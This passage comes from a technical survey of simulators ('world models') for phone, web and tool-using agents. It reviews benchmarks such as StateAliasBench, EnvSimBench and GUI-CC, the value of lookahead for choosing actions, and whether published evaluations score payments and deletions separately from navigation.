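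The team then looked only at sessions whose notes explicitly recorded both files, their locations and what happened to each. The model still got the state wrong in 42 of 51 such sessions (82%) with notes from Mobile-Agent-v2, and in 81 of 105 (77%) with notes from another system, MemGUI-ConAct. The state consists of two yes-or-no facts, whether the file exists at the source and whether it exists at the destination, so a random guess among the four combinations would be wrong 75% of the time.

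In one of these sessions, the user had cancelled the copy of the target file and completed the copy of the distractor, and the notes recorded both actions. The target should have existed at the source but not at the destination. The model placed it at the destination and not at the source, as if the user had moved it. On the bank's site, if a customer deleted an old statement but cancelled the deletion of the loan agreement, the same kind of mistake would make the loan agreement disappear. An evaluator who only checked whether the simulator's notes included the deletion would miss the mistake.

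An 8-billion-parameter model did all the reading in this test, and larger models may do better. GlobeBench provides some evidence, because Saban and colleagues recorded how many turns separated the deciding event from the final action. All 20 models did worse when the gap was more than 40 turns. On 952 items that had a gap this long and also involved effects on things the action did not name, GPT-6 Astra got 33.5% right, while the median for the other models was 2.2%. Distance may not be the main difficulty, though, since most of these items are probably the benchmark's long, all-or-nothing audits.

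### Missing information and poor prediction

A simulator can fail because its input lacks a necessary fact or because it uses the input badly. Liu and colleagues separate the two mathematically. Let $H$ be the full history and $C$ the information that the simulator actually receives, which consists of the current screen, the action and any extra context. Then

$$\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^{\star}_H = \underbrace{I(H; O_{t+1} \mid C)}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(\cdot \mid C)\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot \mid C)\right)}_{\text{poor prediction}}$$

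Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the simulator's average log loss, a penalty that grows as the simulator assigns a lower probability to what really happens. $\mathcal{L}^{\star}_H$ is the lowest loss achievable with the full history. The first term on the right is the information the history contains about the next screen beyond what $C$ provides. The second is the gap between the best possible predictions from $C$, written $p$, and the simulator's own, $q_\theta$.

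In the simplest deletion template, a confirmed and a cancelled deletion are equally likely given the current screen alone, so the missing information is one bit, and a simulator can do no better than give each result a 50% probability. In ordinary use, people might confirm 95% of the deletions they start. The missing information would then be only 0.29 bits, and, as with rarely refused transfers, a simulator could score 95% by always assuming success. StateAliasBench removes this advantage by including one cancelled deletion for every confirmed one.

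When the simulator receives the full history, the first term is zero by definition. Code2World still got only 11.5% of the file pairs right with the full history, so its remaining errors came from poor prediction. It got 85.5% right with the true state, which is a much shorter input. A longer history would therefore do little for this simulator. It needs to receive the relevant facts in a form it can use, or to learn to extract them. The percentages give only a rough idea of the two terms, because PairCorrect does not measure log loss.

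In another check, the team swapped the true states between the two sessions in each of 100 pairs. The simulators' predictions followed the swapped states, and none matched the original session's result. Code2World's predictions matched the other session's result 92% of the time, as often as they had been right with the correct states. Because the simulators rely so heavily on the supplied state, an error in estimating it would usually cause an error on the predicted page.

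In one recorded case, missing information led to a false success. A phone agent had to delete q2a8_banana.mp3 but deleted q2a8_fancy_banana.mp3 by mistake. Code2World, using only the current screen, predicted that a search would not show q2a8_banana.mp3, as if the agent had deleted the right file. When it was also given the state from the trained estimator, it correctly predicted that the file would still be there. The agent without this information declared the task complete, while the agent with it went on to delete the right file. This was one of a small number of extra successes in the team's tests on the AndroidWorld benchmark.

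### Scoring the stored data directly

In StateAliasBench, a simulator's mistake about stored data counts only when it affects a later screen. An evaluator with access to the data can check the data immediately after the action. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) does this for software tools, such as programs for managing reservations or investment funds. These tools have no web pages, but they do change stored records.

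The benchmark has 400 items from 167 environments. For each item, the simulator receives all the stored data, a tool call and the code that carries out the call. It has to predict the tool's reply and list every change to the data. A program applies the listed changes to the old data and compares the result with what the real tool produced. The reply and the data get separate scores, and each must match exactly.

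The team reports accuracy by how much data an action changes. The table shows the range across seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on an expanded set with 100 items for each number of changes. Newer models have since replaced them.

| Changes to stored data | Stored data correct | Reply correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% | 57–69% |
| 1 | 53–81% | 27–95% |
| 2 | 22–39% | 33–93% |
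| 3 | 0–30% | 24–100% |
| 5 | 1–6% | 27–87% |
| 7 | 6–24% | 11–89% |
| 12 | 0–10% | 23–56% |

On the original 400 items, the best model got the stored data right 42.3% of the time. But 100 of those items involve no change, so a baseline that copied the old data would score 25%. On the 300 items where something did change, the best model scored 23.0%.

The reply was often correct even when the data was wrong. Among the original items with five changes, GLM-5 gave the right reply in 90% of the cases where it got the data wrong. A simulated bank site with the same fault would show "£200 sent" on the next page but keep an incorrect ledger. Neither the user nor a judge comparing pages would notice until someone opened the statement.

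Some failures come from values that no simulator could predict. In one item, the model must predict the effects of verifying a one-time password, which include recording the exact time. Qwen3.5-397B identified all five fields that change but got the time wrong by 34 seconds, so its whole answer counted as wrong. Such values, including times and automatically generated record numbers, appeared in 23% to 28% of the failures with three or more changes. Ignoring them would raise the scores, but most of the failures involved no such value.

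Side effects were a more general weakness. When a correct answer had three or more changes, including a new record such as a log entry, the models that failed left out the record in 68% to 79% of cases. Wang and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4 was worse at predicting the further effects of an action than its direct effects in text games. On a bank's site, the new record might be a fee or an entry in the list of payments.

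The models also wrongly predicted failures even though their input contained the correct data. In one item, the stored data listed a task as "in progress", and the tool call marked it as complete. DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the task was already complete and changed nothing. In another, three models rejected wildlife sightings for having invalid latitudes, including 38.75 degrees, although no latitude rule would have excluded them. The models seem to have relied on how such software usually behaves instead of on the code they were given.

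Liu, Hui and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, only on tool calls that changed something. On calls that failed or changed nothing, it kept the stored data correct 96% of the time but never gave the correct reply. It tended to announce success where the real tool returned an error or a brief acknowledgement. When calls of both kinds were added to the training data, it replied correctly to between 73% and 78% of them, depending on the mixture. WebWorld and Qwen-AgentWorld were trained on data filtered to remove transitions with no visible change, and this result suggests that such filtering can teach a simulator to report false successes.

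The number of changes is a poor guide to how serious an action is. Blocking ten dates in a holiday rental's calendar makes ten changes, and the owner can reverse them all. Closing an account is more serious but might change only one field, from "open" to "closed". Calls that repeat one simple change many times are relatively easy to predict, which explains why accuracy rises again at seven changes. The benchmark labels each change as an addition, a modification or a deletion, so the team could score deletions separately from the existing data, but they do not report such a score.

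### Whether earlier changes persist

When an agent practises inside a simulator, the simulator has to keep the effects of past actions across screens it generated itself. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-CC*, tested this on phone apps by using each predicted screen as the input for the next step. They ran 500 recorded sessions with fixed actions, and 200 tasks in 30 apps in which GPT-5.5, as the agent, chose the actions.

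A judge, also GPT-5.5, rated each finished session for "state and context persistence" on five yes-or-no criteria. One criterion is whether a change such as a saved item, a selected option or an installed app remains visible on later screens where it is relevant. The others cover continuity between screens, consistency of the task's subject, sensible navigation and whether later screens depend on earlier ones. The score is the average of the five, so a simulator that lost a saved item could still get 80% if the judge marked it down only for that.

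| Simulator | Fixed actions, no history | Fixed actions, with history | Agent's actions, no history | Agent's actions, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.9 | 65.0 | 57.5 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.9 | 59.5 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Code2World | 21.7 | 38.0 | 38.3 | 54.2 |
| gWorld-8B | 4.0 | 7.0 | 13.3 | 44.2 |

History helped every simulator that could use it, but it included at most the last three screens and actions. A simulator would have no record of a deletion four steps back unless a more recent screen still showed its effect. GPT-5.5 served as simulator, agent and judge, so its lead in the last two columns calls for some caution.

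Fu and colleagues found that the judge could be too lenient. Sessions with high persistence scores often contained the wrong item, an old search query or a saved change that had not carried over. They also examined 200 failed sessions by hand and attributed about 25% of the failures to inconsistency with earlier screens. That group includes missing saved items, lost search text and rearranged home screens, and they do not give separate figures.

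Deletions are harder for this judge to check than additions. Its instructions require visible evidence that a change has persisted, and all their examples are of things that should still be there. The only evidence of a deletion is an item's absence from a list, which the judge can see only if the session returns to that list.

The persistence score also does not depend on whether the original change was real. The judge receives the predicted screens and the actions but no real screens, and its instructions are to assess continuity, not correctness. If a simulator showed a refused £200 transfer as sent and showed the reduced balance on every later page, the judge could give it full marks for persistence. A simulator that correctly showed the refusal but failed to reflect it two screens later would score lower.

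Fu and colleagues check persistence more directly in the tasks where the agent chooses its own actions. Annotators wrote an ordered list of milestones for each task, some of which require a change to be visible after the agent leaves the page or reopens the app. GPT-5.5 reached 70.9% of the milestones in order with history and 51.2% without it, and Code2World reached 32.2% and 19.4%. These figures combine persistence milestones with ordinary ones, such as opening the right page. Scoring the persistence milestones separately would better test whether saved changes last.

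## Whether higher fidelity leads to better choices of action

In lookahead, an agent uses a simulator to choose its next action. The agent proposes several candidate actions, the simulator predicts the result of each, and an evaluator, usually a language model, picks the most promising one. A more accurate prediction helps only if it leads the evaluator to a better action. On the account page, for example, predicting every line of the "Statements" menu correctly might have no effect on whether the agent sends the £200.

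### Fixed predictions and different evaluators

*Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the benefit of lookahead comes from the predictions themselves. It used 3,000 steps from recorded phone sessions in Android Control. At each step, a small agent, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, proposed up to three actions, and Code2World-8B predicted the screen that would follow each one. A choice counted as correct if it matched the recorded action. The agent's first choice was correct on 43.8% of steps, and at least one candidate was correct on 56.1%, so always picking the best candidate would have raised accuracy by 12.3 percentage points.

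With the same candidates and predictions, lookahead lowered accuracy by 1.4 points when Qwen2.5-VL-7B was the evaluator. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the choosing, accuracy rose by 1.7 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a gain of 2.5. Converting Code2World's HTML into an accessibility tree or plain text reduced the gain with Opus to 1.2 points.

Opus overrode the agent's first choice on 797 steps. On 366 of these, the override changed whether the choice was correct. The net gain was 2.5 points, or about 75 steps, so roughly 220 overrides corrected a wrong choice and 145 replaced a correct one. No signal available before the action could reliably distinguish the helpful overrides from the harmful ones.

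To separate the simulator's contribution from the evaluator's, Tang and colleagues define decision value as

$$\mathrm{DV}_M(W \mid E_\theta) = M(E_\psi; W) - M(E_\theta)$$

Here $W$ is the simulator and $M$ is any measure of how well an evaluator chooses. The evaluator $E_\theta$ receives only the goal, the current screen and the action. $E_\psi$ is trained the same way but also receives the simulator's predictions. They propose that builders report this value alongside fidelity scores and the total gain from lookahead.

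### A ranker that predicts no screens

For $E_\theta$, the team trained Direct Action Ranking (DAR), a model that scores each candidate by how likely it is to match the recorded action. The measure $M$ was AUC, here the probability that a correct candidate scores higher than a wrong one. DAR's AUC was 0.957, compared with 0.775 for the agent's own confidence. Adding Code2World's predictions changed the AUC by −0.0003 on one set of candidates and +0.0005 on another, so the predictions' decision value was indistinguishable from zero.

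This result is understandable because Code2World works from the goal, the current screen and the action, all of which DAR also receives. Its predictions therefore cannot give DAR any new facts about the particular phone or account. They can only add general knowledge of how apps behave, which DAR had apparently already learned well enough. For example, if the bank's form does not show the remaining daily limit, neither model has that information. A simulator with access to the ledger, or to an earlier notice about the limit, could have a positive decision value for the same choice.

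DAR also did well on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in Android apps. The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| Agent proposing the actions | Agent's first choice | Lookahead, separate evaluator | Lookahead, agent as evaluator | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Maverick | 18.1% | 25.3% | 23.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.9% | 27.6% | 28.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 40.8% | 42.2% | 40.8% | 46.6% |

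DAR's gains over the first choice ranged from 5.8 to 16.4 points. Its lead over lookahead does not measure decision value, though, because DAR had training that the lookahead evaluators did not. The near-zero decision value also applies only to ranking recorded steps. Removing one part of DAR's training objective lowered its AUC by just 0.023 but its success on AndroidWorld by 6 points, so a small change in ranking can apparently have a large effect over a whole task.

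On 14 unfamiliar Korean-language apps, every version of lookahead ranked actions worse than the agent's own confidence did. Results were mixed on MiniWob, a set of short, simplified web tasks. Lookahead completed more tasks than DAR with Qwen3-VL-8B (38.9% vs. 32.0%) but fewer with Qwen3-VL-235B (40.8% vs. 44.4%).

On MiniWob, lookahead raised Qwen3-VL-8B's overall success rate by 10.4 points, but its success on date tasks fell from 85% to zero. Averages can hide failures like this one, which could lead an agent to buy a non-refundable flight for the wrong day.

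### Tests in which predictions help

Xiao and colleagues also tried lookahead on MiniWob, where GPT-4o alone scored 64.3%. Lookahead with WebWorld as the simulator raised the score by 0.5 to 3.2 points. The largest gain came with GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o as the evaluator, a change that added 2 points with the same simulator. The standard error of the 64.3% baseline is 1.9 points, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

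Liu and colleagues gave Code2World an estimate of the hidden state based on the session's history. On AndroidWorld, this raised a GPT-5.4 agent's success rate from 58.6% to 60.6% and a Qwen3-VL-8B agent's from 44.8% to 47.4%, compared with ordinary Code2World lookahead. These gains amount to two or three tasks, even though the same estimate had raised Code2World's average score on StateAliasBench's pairs from zero to 77.4%. Most AndroidWorld tasks probably do not depend on the kinds of hidden state that StateAliasBench tests.

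*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* reports a larger gain on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena. GPT-4o completed 13.9% of tasks when it proposed one action at a time and 21.8% when it proposed five and ranked them. Adding the discriminative model's predictions raised this to 28.5%. More than half of the total improvement came without a simulator. The gain from adding the predictions amounts to about 11 of the benchmark's 165 tasks, so it has a wide margin of error.

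The same team found that predictions helped a trained ranker, which seems to conflict with DAR's result. Without predictions, the ranker put the best action ahead of all four alternatives 55.8% of the time. This rose to 67.6% with WebWorld-8B's full page trees and 72.7% with the discriminative model's short descriptions. The figure without predictions comes from another team's paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gain. The comparison between the two simulators is more reliable, and the discriminative model, which reproduces less of the page, did better.

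Xu and colleagues compared output formats on AndroidWorld. For each step, the agent proposed three actions, MobileWorldModel predicted their results, and Gemini 3 Flash chose among them. All rows except the last use the M3A agent framework.

| Agent | No simulator | Change description | Full description | Rendered HTML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6% | 66.6% | 67.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 63.8% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
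| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.9% | 53.2% | 52.2% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1% | 44.6% | 39.0% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with Mobile-Agent-v3.5 | 57.2% | 55.2% | 51.9% | 51.1% |

The HTML version scored 96.5 out of 100 for Action Adherence, but all four M3A agents completed more tasks with a short description of the change than with the HTML. Under Mobile-Agent-v3.5, which already makes the agent reason and reflect more, every format reduced success. Xu and colleagues explain that when the agent has already proposed the right action, a wrong prediction can lead the evaluator to reject it.

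The gains in the table may also overstate the value of the predictions, because the agents without a simulator did not have Gemini choosing among three candidates. Having Gemini choose might have helped even without the predictions, as ranking five candidates did on WebArena-Lite.

Flawed simulators can still be useful for training. After Qwen3-VL-8B trained on sessions inside the HTML simulator, its accuracy on recorded Android Control steps fell from 40.2% to 28.7%. The simulator tended to place buttons near the centre of the screen, and the agent learned to tap there. But its success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 40.1% to 45.0%, which the team tentatively attributes to better planning.

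### Whether an action takes effect

In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) examined which parts of a prediction matter when choosing an action. They used ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, because a planning program can calculate the shortest solution and grade every choice exactly. At each of 1,590 decisions, a language model rated four candidate actions, one of which was impossible at that point, such as taking an object from a cupboard in another part of the room. They varied only the note attached to each candidate.

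| Note attached to each candidate | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Own simulation, with success or failure corrected | 72.8% | 87.5% | 87.6% |
| True result, without newly visible objects | 74.8% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Full true result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| True result with success and failure swapped | 57.9% | 77.8% | 75.5% |

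The models clearly used the notes, since true results helped and swapped ones hurt. Their own simulations made almost no difference.

Chen and Chen scored each simulation in two ways. Executability is whether it correctly predicts that the action will take effect. Content is the overlap between the objects it reveals and those the game reveals, measured by F1. They then fitted a logistic regression,

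$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \alpha + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 c + \dots$$

where $x$ is the share of the four candidates with correct executability and $c$ is the average content score. The omitted terms include whether the model chose correctly without a note. The estimates of $\beta_1$ were 4.9, 4.7 and 7.0 for the three models. One more correct prediction among the four raises $x$ by 0.25, which multiplies the odds of a correct choice by between 3.2 and 5.7. Content had a weak effect for Llama and no detectable effect for the others. The regression alone cannot show causation, because some situations may simply be harder in every respect, but the gains from correcting success or failure suggest that executability really does matter.

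A false success is an executability error in which the simulator predicts that an impossible action will work. Llama predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions, compared with 25% for Qwen and 27% for Gemma. When the prompt told the models to check first whether the action was possible, these rates fell to 32%, 11% and 3%. Choices barely improved despite this large reduction, and only Qwen gained, by 1.3 points. Gemma mostly flagged failures that it already avoided without a note. Llama also began to predict failure for a quarter of the actions that worked.

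Over whole games, simulations helped even though they were mostly wrong about where things were. Qwen won 81.3% of 134 games with no notes, 90.3% with its own simulations and 88.8% with true results. When it followed a simulation that placed the target object somewhere new, the object was there only 32% of the time. Notes that only repeated what Qwen had seen at each location raised its success rate to 87.3%, so reminders accounted for much of the benefit.

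For the bank, executability would distinguish a confirmation from a refusal, but not a £200 payment to R. Osei from one to somebody else, since both take effect. The consequences of a mistake are also very different in ALFWorld, where an impossible action wastes one step and a possible but poor one adds about 1.5 steps on average. The team obtained the true results by replaying the game, trying each candidate action and restoring the earlier state, which nobody can do with real payments.

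### Plans from the simulator in the real environment

The consistency ratio of Li and colleagues tests longer plans. An agent attempts a task inside the simulator, and the team then runs the same actions in the real environment:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{success rate of the simulator's action sequences when run for real}}{\text{success rate of the agent acting in the real environment}}$$

With the trained Qwen2.5-7B simulator, the ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. Next-state accuracy was higher in WebShop (79.1%) than in TextWorld (70.6%), the reverse of their order by ratio, partly because exact matching understates accuracy in TextWorld. WebShop's ratio is low mainly because the simulated search results are wrong. Starting the simulation from real search results raised GPT-4o's ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1.

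A high ratio does not rule out false successes. In TextWorld, all of GPT-4o-mini's simulated runs succeeded, but the same actions succeeded only 69.4% of the time in the real game, so at least 30.6% of the simulated successes were false. The ratio for this agent was 0.71, and the average across agents was above 0.9.

### What task success shows about irreversible actions

These studies group their results, for example by app, difficulty or whether the agent has already seen the information it needs, but none of the groupings separates irreversible actions. AndroidWorld's text-message tasks come close, because a sent message can't reliably be recalled, but there are only six. On these tasks with Llama-4 Maverick, DAR completed 33% of runs and lookahead with a separate evaluator completed 22%, a difference of two runs out of 18.

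The most direct test is another WebShop experiment by Li and colleagues, who treat checkout as irreversible because it ends the session. The agent simulated the checkout before buying and went ahead only if the simulator predicted success. All seven agents completed more tasks with these checks. With up to four checks per task, GPT-4o's completion rate rose from 29.4% to 33.9% and GPT-5's rose from 51.0% to 53.8%. With up to fifty, the rates were 36.7% for GPT-4o and 51.5% for GPT-5.

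The team reports only overall success, so it is unclear how many wrong purchases the checks prevented or how many right ones they blocked. Preventing a wrong purchase raises the success rate only if the agent then finds the right product, so the benefit could be larger than these gains suggest. The team also did not compare this agent with one that reconsidered each purchase without a simulator, which would be necessary to measure decision value.

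Success rates on resettable tasks do provide some evidence about irreversible actions. AndroidWorld uses a program to check the final state of the device, so a success shows that the required change really happened. But failures can have very different costs. If $S$ is the success rate, $f_{\text{stop}}$ the share of tasks in which the agent fails harmlessly and $f_{\text{harm}}$ the share in which its failure does lasting damage, then

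$$f_{\text{stop}} + f_{\text{harm}} = 1 - S, \qquad \text{expected cost of failure} = f_{\text{stop}}\,c_{\text{stop}} + f_{\text{harm}}\,c_{\text{harm}}$$

where $c_{\text{stop}}$ and $c_{\text{harm}}$ are the costs of each kind of failure. Two agents could each complete 60% of payment tasks, one giving up on the rest and the other sending half of the remaining payments to the wrong person. Their success rates would be the same, and a reset would erase the difference before the next run.

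A successful run can include an irreversible mistake. In one of the runs that Liu and colleagues counted as a success, the agent first deleted the wrong MP3 file.

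## Whether published scores separate consequential actions from navigation

None of the eight evaluations in the table below scores consequential actions, such as payments and deletions, separately from navigation. An overall average can hide how well a simulator predicts these actions. The evaluations test simulators of websites, phone apps and office software, and divide their results by other categories, such as page format, type of environment or number of steps predicted.

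"Not stated" means that the publishers do not give the information. "Probably" marks an inference from how they collected the data.

| Evaluation | Source of the test transitions | Number | Results reported by | Can submissions, payments or deletions occur? | Separate score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues: choice between two pages, and coverage | People's sessions on WebArena's sandbox sites | 100 | Model only | Yes, the sites accept orders and posts | No |
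| Fang and colleagues: WebEvolver | Agents' sessions on live websites | Not stated | Steps predicted ahead | Not stated | No |
| Xiao and colleagues: WebWorld-Bench | Held-out sessions from the training pipeline | Not stated | Nine groups, mostly page formats | Probably small submissions, with few or no payments | No |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld*: AgentWorldBench | Agents' sessions on nine established benchmarks | 2,170, about 200 of them web pages | Seven environments | Yes in terminals; not stated for web pages | No |
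| Zheng and colleagues: Code2World | Recorded phone sessions from two datasets | Not stated | Dataset | Not stated | No |
| Guan and colleagues: Computer-Using World Model | Successful tasks in Word, Excel and PowerPoint | 339 | One total from eight aspects of the screen | Probably deletions within documents | No |
| Fu and colleagues: GUI-CC | Recorded phone sessions, and tasks in 30 apps | 500 sessions and 200 tasks | Type of consistency, with and without history | Yes, at least saved items and installed apps | No |
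| Liu and colleagues: StateAliasBench | Sessions in real Android apps | 800 pairs | Four kinds of hidden state | Yes, file deletions | No, deletions share a score with copies and moves |

Xiao and colleagues also summarize the evaluation of ViMo, a simulator of phone apps, which measured visual similarity, instruction accuracy and functional availability and included user studies. Like the accuracy, completeness and relevance that Xu and colleagues rated on MobileWorldBench, these measures describe the quality of a prediction and don't show which actions a test set contains.

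The average score on a test set with no consequential actions is a fair measure of navigation and harmless changes. Including a few consequential actions can make the average more misleading, because the test then appears to cover payments even though they barely affect the result. The published descriptions of WebWorld-Bench and AgentWorldBench narrow down what the tests contain, but they don't give enough detail to count the consequential actions.

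### The nine groups of WebWorld-Bench

WebWorld-Bench's overall score is the unweighted average of nine group scores. Four groups cover long sessions, large page changes, small page changes and sessions with several tabs. The other five each cover an output format: XML, HTML, Markdown, the text format of the browser-testing tool Playwright, and natural-language descriptions. No group is defined by what an action does to the user's money, files or messages.

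The two groups based on the size of the change can each include both consequential and inconsequential actions. To find small changes, Xiao and colleagues had a language model pick out actions such as opening a drop-down menu or ticking a checkbox. Deleting one document from a long list could also count as a small change. A £200 transfer that opens a confirmation page would count as a large change, as would following a link to a news article.

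The number of items is not stated, but it can be roughly guessed from the Web Turing Scores, since each is a share of the items. Most scores are whole percentages, which would fit 100 items per group, and a few end in .5, which would fit 200. That suggests roughly 900 to 1,800 items in total, though averaging over repeated runs could produce the same pattern.

### How the WebWorld team collected its pages

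Xiao and colleagues built the test set with the same pipeline as the training data and kept the test items out of training. The rules for collecting training data therefore also limit what the test can contain. The pipeline combines random crawling, free exploration by agents working from four prompts, and agents carrying out set tasks.

| Part of the pipeline | Sessions | Published rule on consequential actions |
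|---|---|---|
| Random crawling | 293,511 | None |
| Exploration, agent sets its own goals | 38,356 across all four prompts | No payments or other high-risk or privacy-sensitive operations |
| Exploration, later steps depend on earlier ones | | None |
| Exploration, tasks that combine several kinds of input | | No payments, real personal data or high-risk privacy actions |
| Exploration, curiosity | | No submitting forms, posting, paying, deleting, registering or logging in |
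| Set tasks | 94,001 | None |

Where the table has "None", the team may still have used an unpublished safeguard, such as a list of buttons for the crawler to avoid.

The random crawler contributed 69% of these sessions. Its 3 to 10 steps per site could include clicking buttons and filling in forms. A rough calculation shows how rarely this would lead to a purchase. Suppose an outcome requires $k$ particular actions in a row, and each has a probability $q$ of being the crawler's next choice. With one attempt in each of $N$ sessions, the expected number of times the crawler reaches that outcome is

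$$E = N q^k$$

If a purchase takes five actions and $q$ is 1 in 20, the expected number of purchases in the whole crawl is about 0.09. Counting all six points in a ten-step session where a five-action sequence could start raises this to about 0.55. Signing up for a newsletter might take only two actions, typing in a box and clicking a button, and the first calculation would then give about 730 sign-ups. Many of these would fail because the crawler would need to type a valid email address. The crawl therefore probably contains many small form submissions and almost no payments. Deletions are also unlikely, since on most sites a visitor has to log in before there is anything to delete.

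Two other details make completed purchases less likely. The crawler obeyed robots.txt, a file where a site lists pages crawlers should avoid, and shops often list their basket and checkout pages there. The team also did not create fictional people whose details the software could enter in forms. Without a name, address and card number, neither a crawler nor an agent would get far through a checkout.

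The exploration agents did more than follow links. In the prompt for sessions with long dependencies, actions that change the current page rank above those that load a new one, and filling in a three-step form is worth far more than clicking on three unrelated news titles. In the prompt's shopping example, the agent chooses a size and colour, then adds the item to the cart, an action rated only LOW on WebGuard's scale. Under the same prompt, the agent must undo its latest action when it reaches a dead end, which is possible only if the action is reversible. These sessions should therefore contain many reversible changes, but probably few irreversible ones.

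They may be especially common in the long-session group, which uses only sessions of more than ten steps. The random crawler stopped at ten, so the group's items must come from agents.

Payments are most likely in the set tasks. One published example is "book a flight". The team kept only successful runs but does not define success for a booking. Another prompt in the paper, for creating agents' practice tasks inside the simulator, turns the goal of booking a one-way flight from New York to London into filling in the flight form and checking that search results appear. If the agents on the real pages treated bookings the same way, they stopped long before paying.

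It is also unclear where agents carried out the set tasks. The main text describes them using the corresponding websites, but the training data table lists the tasks' source as synthetic benchmarks and marks them as not coming from real-world sites. This matters because an agent can safely complete an order on a sandbox copy of a shop.

The published action counts do not separate consequential actions from navigation. They cover only the training data and classify actions by type of input, with clicks making up 77%. Actions such as scrolling, hovering, going to an address, switching tabs or waiting are very unlikely to change anything lasting. Together with messages to the user and declarations that a task is impossible, they make up about 15% of the actions. The counts do not show which of the other 85% are harmless and which are consequential.

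If the team also applied its filter that removes unchanged pages to the test data, WebWorld-Bench has few successful payments and no payments that a site silently refused. Its scores would then mostly measure navigation and small, reversible changes.

### The selection of items in AgentWorldBench

AgentWorldBench uses tasks that other researchers wrote to test agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes running five models as agents on nine established benchmarks and recording how the real environments responded. Four text environments (terminals, software engineering, web search and calls to software tools) make up 72.4% of the items. Android apps, web pages and desktop systems make up 9.2% each.

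For the text environments, the team took the first turn of each session, the last turn and three random turns in between. For apps, web pages and desktops, it chose harder turns because it considered some operations, such as typing into a field, too simple, but it does not explain how it measured difficulty. It then kept a random half of all the items.

Choosing harder turns probably removed a lot of plain typing, but it did not necessarily add consequential actions. A page can be hard to predict just because it has a lot of new content. Web search is the hardest environment for every model in the comparison, with a top score of 37.82 out of 100, but running a search makes no lasting change. An "Order deleted" notice, however, may be one of the easiest on a shop's site to predict if the deletion works.

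The text environments include lasting changes. The judge for terminal items checks whether the simulator keeps track of changes to files, and the judge for software engineering checks whether edits persist. But commands that delete files and commands that display them count toward the same terminal score, so the published results do not show whether a simulator that does well on terminals predicts deletions well or only reproduces file contents well.

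The team does not state how many of the about 200 web items involve a submission, a payment or a deletion. If four of them did (2%), a simulator that scored 100 on those four instead of zero would raise its web score by 2 points. The overall score is the plain average of the seven environments, so it would rise by only about 0.3 points. The top two models are 0.46 points apart overall, so even the largest possible difference on those four items would not change which is first.

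The team also filtered the training data for apps, web pages and desktops, removing turns with no effective change and sessions disrupted by HTTP errors or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to block automated visitors. Sites often put a CAPTCHA in front of registration or checkout, so excluding those sessions may have removed some of the ones that came closest to a consequential action.

The team does not say whether it applied the same filters to the benchmark. The judge's instructions for web pages cover cases in which the real page is unchanged, loading or blocked, which suggests that at least some of these cases remain in the benchmark. If so, AgentWorldBench may be better than WebWorld-Bench at detecting when a simulator wrongly shows a payment as successful, though it still would not report that result separately.

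### Sandbox sites, live sites and phone apps

Of the web evaluations in the table, the two tests by Chae and colleagues have the clearest potential to include consequential actions. WebArena's shop accepts orders, its forum accepts posts, and its content management site lets an agent create and revise pages. Xiao and colleagues give the page that loads after a form submission as an example of a typical WebArena transition. In at least one of the 100 test items, a click makes a small lasting change by adding a fruit tea to a wish list. But each test produces only one average per model, which combines orders, posts, searches and map lookups.

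Chae and colleagues came closer to a useful breakdown when they sorted 50 wrong predictions by type of error. Of these, 8 came from the shop, 11 from the content management site, 11 from the software development site GitLab, 10 from the forum and 10 from the map. They could also have counted how many of the 50 followed an order, a post or a saved edit.

Scores broken down by website are a poor substitute for separate scores on consequential actions, because a single score for a shopping site cannot distinguish a problem with search results from a problem with checkout. After Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on sessions simulated by WebWorld, its success rate on WebArena rose by 18.3 points on the forum and 12.0 on GitLab, but by only 3.6 on shopping tasks. The larger Qwen3-14B gained 8.6 points on the same shopping tasks, so the smaller model's low gain may not mean that WebWorld predicts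 purchases badly. Chae and colleagues' simulator also helped least on the shopping site, and they suggest the cause is the huge variety of product lists.

The agents in WebEvolver worked on live websites, and the published prompt does not forbid them to buy or submit anything. The choice of sites may have had much the same effect as a ban. Fang and colleagues tested agents on tasks from Mind2Web-Live and WebVoyager, but excluded 48 websites from the first and five from the second. They did this because their software could not reach some sites, due to its location or blocked IP addresses, not for safety reasons. About half of the 48 sell or reserve something, such as flights (United, Delta and Ryanair), tickets (StubHub) or restaurant tables (Resy). The five from WebVoyager include Amazon, Booking and Google Flights.

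Many of the remaining WebVoyager sites, such as Allrecipes, BBC News, the Cambridge Dictionary and Wolfram Alpha, are mainly for looking things up. Fang and colleagues do not state which sites supplied the transitions for scoring the simulator. If they used the same selection of sites, the transitions probably include few purchases. Readers could not tell this from the scores, which are grouped by the number of simulated steps since the last real page, not by what each action did.

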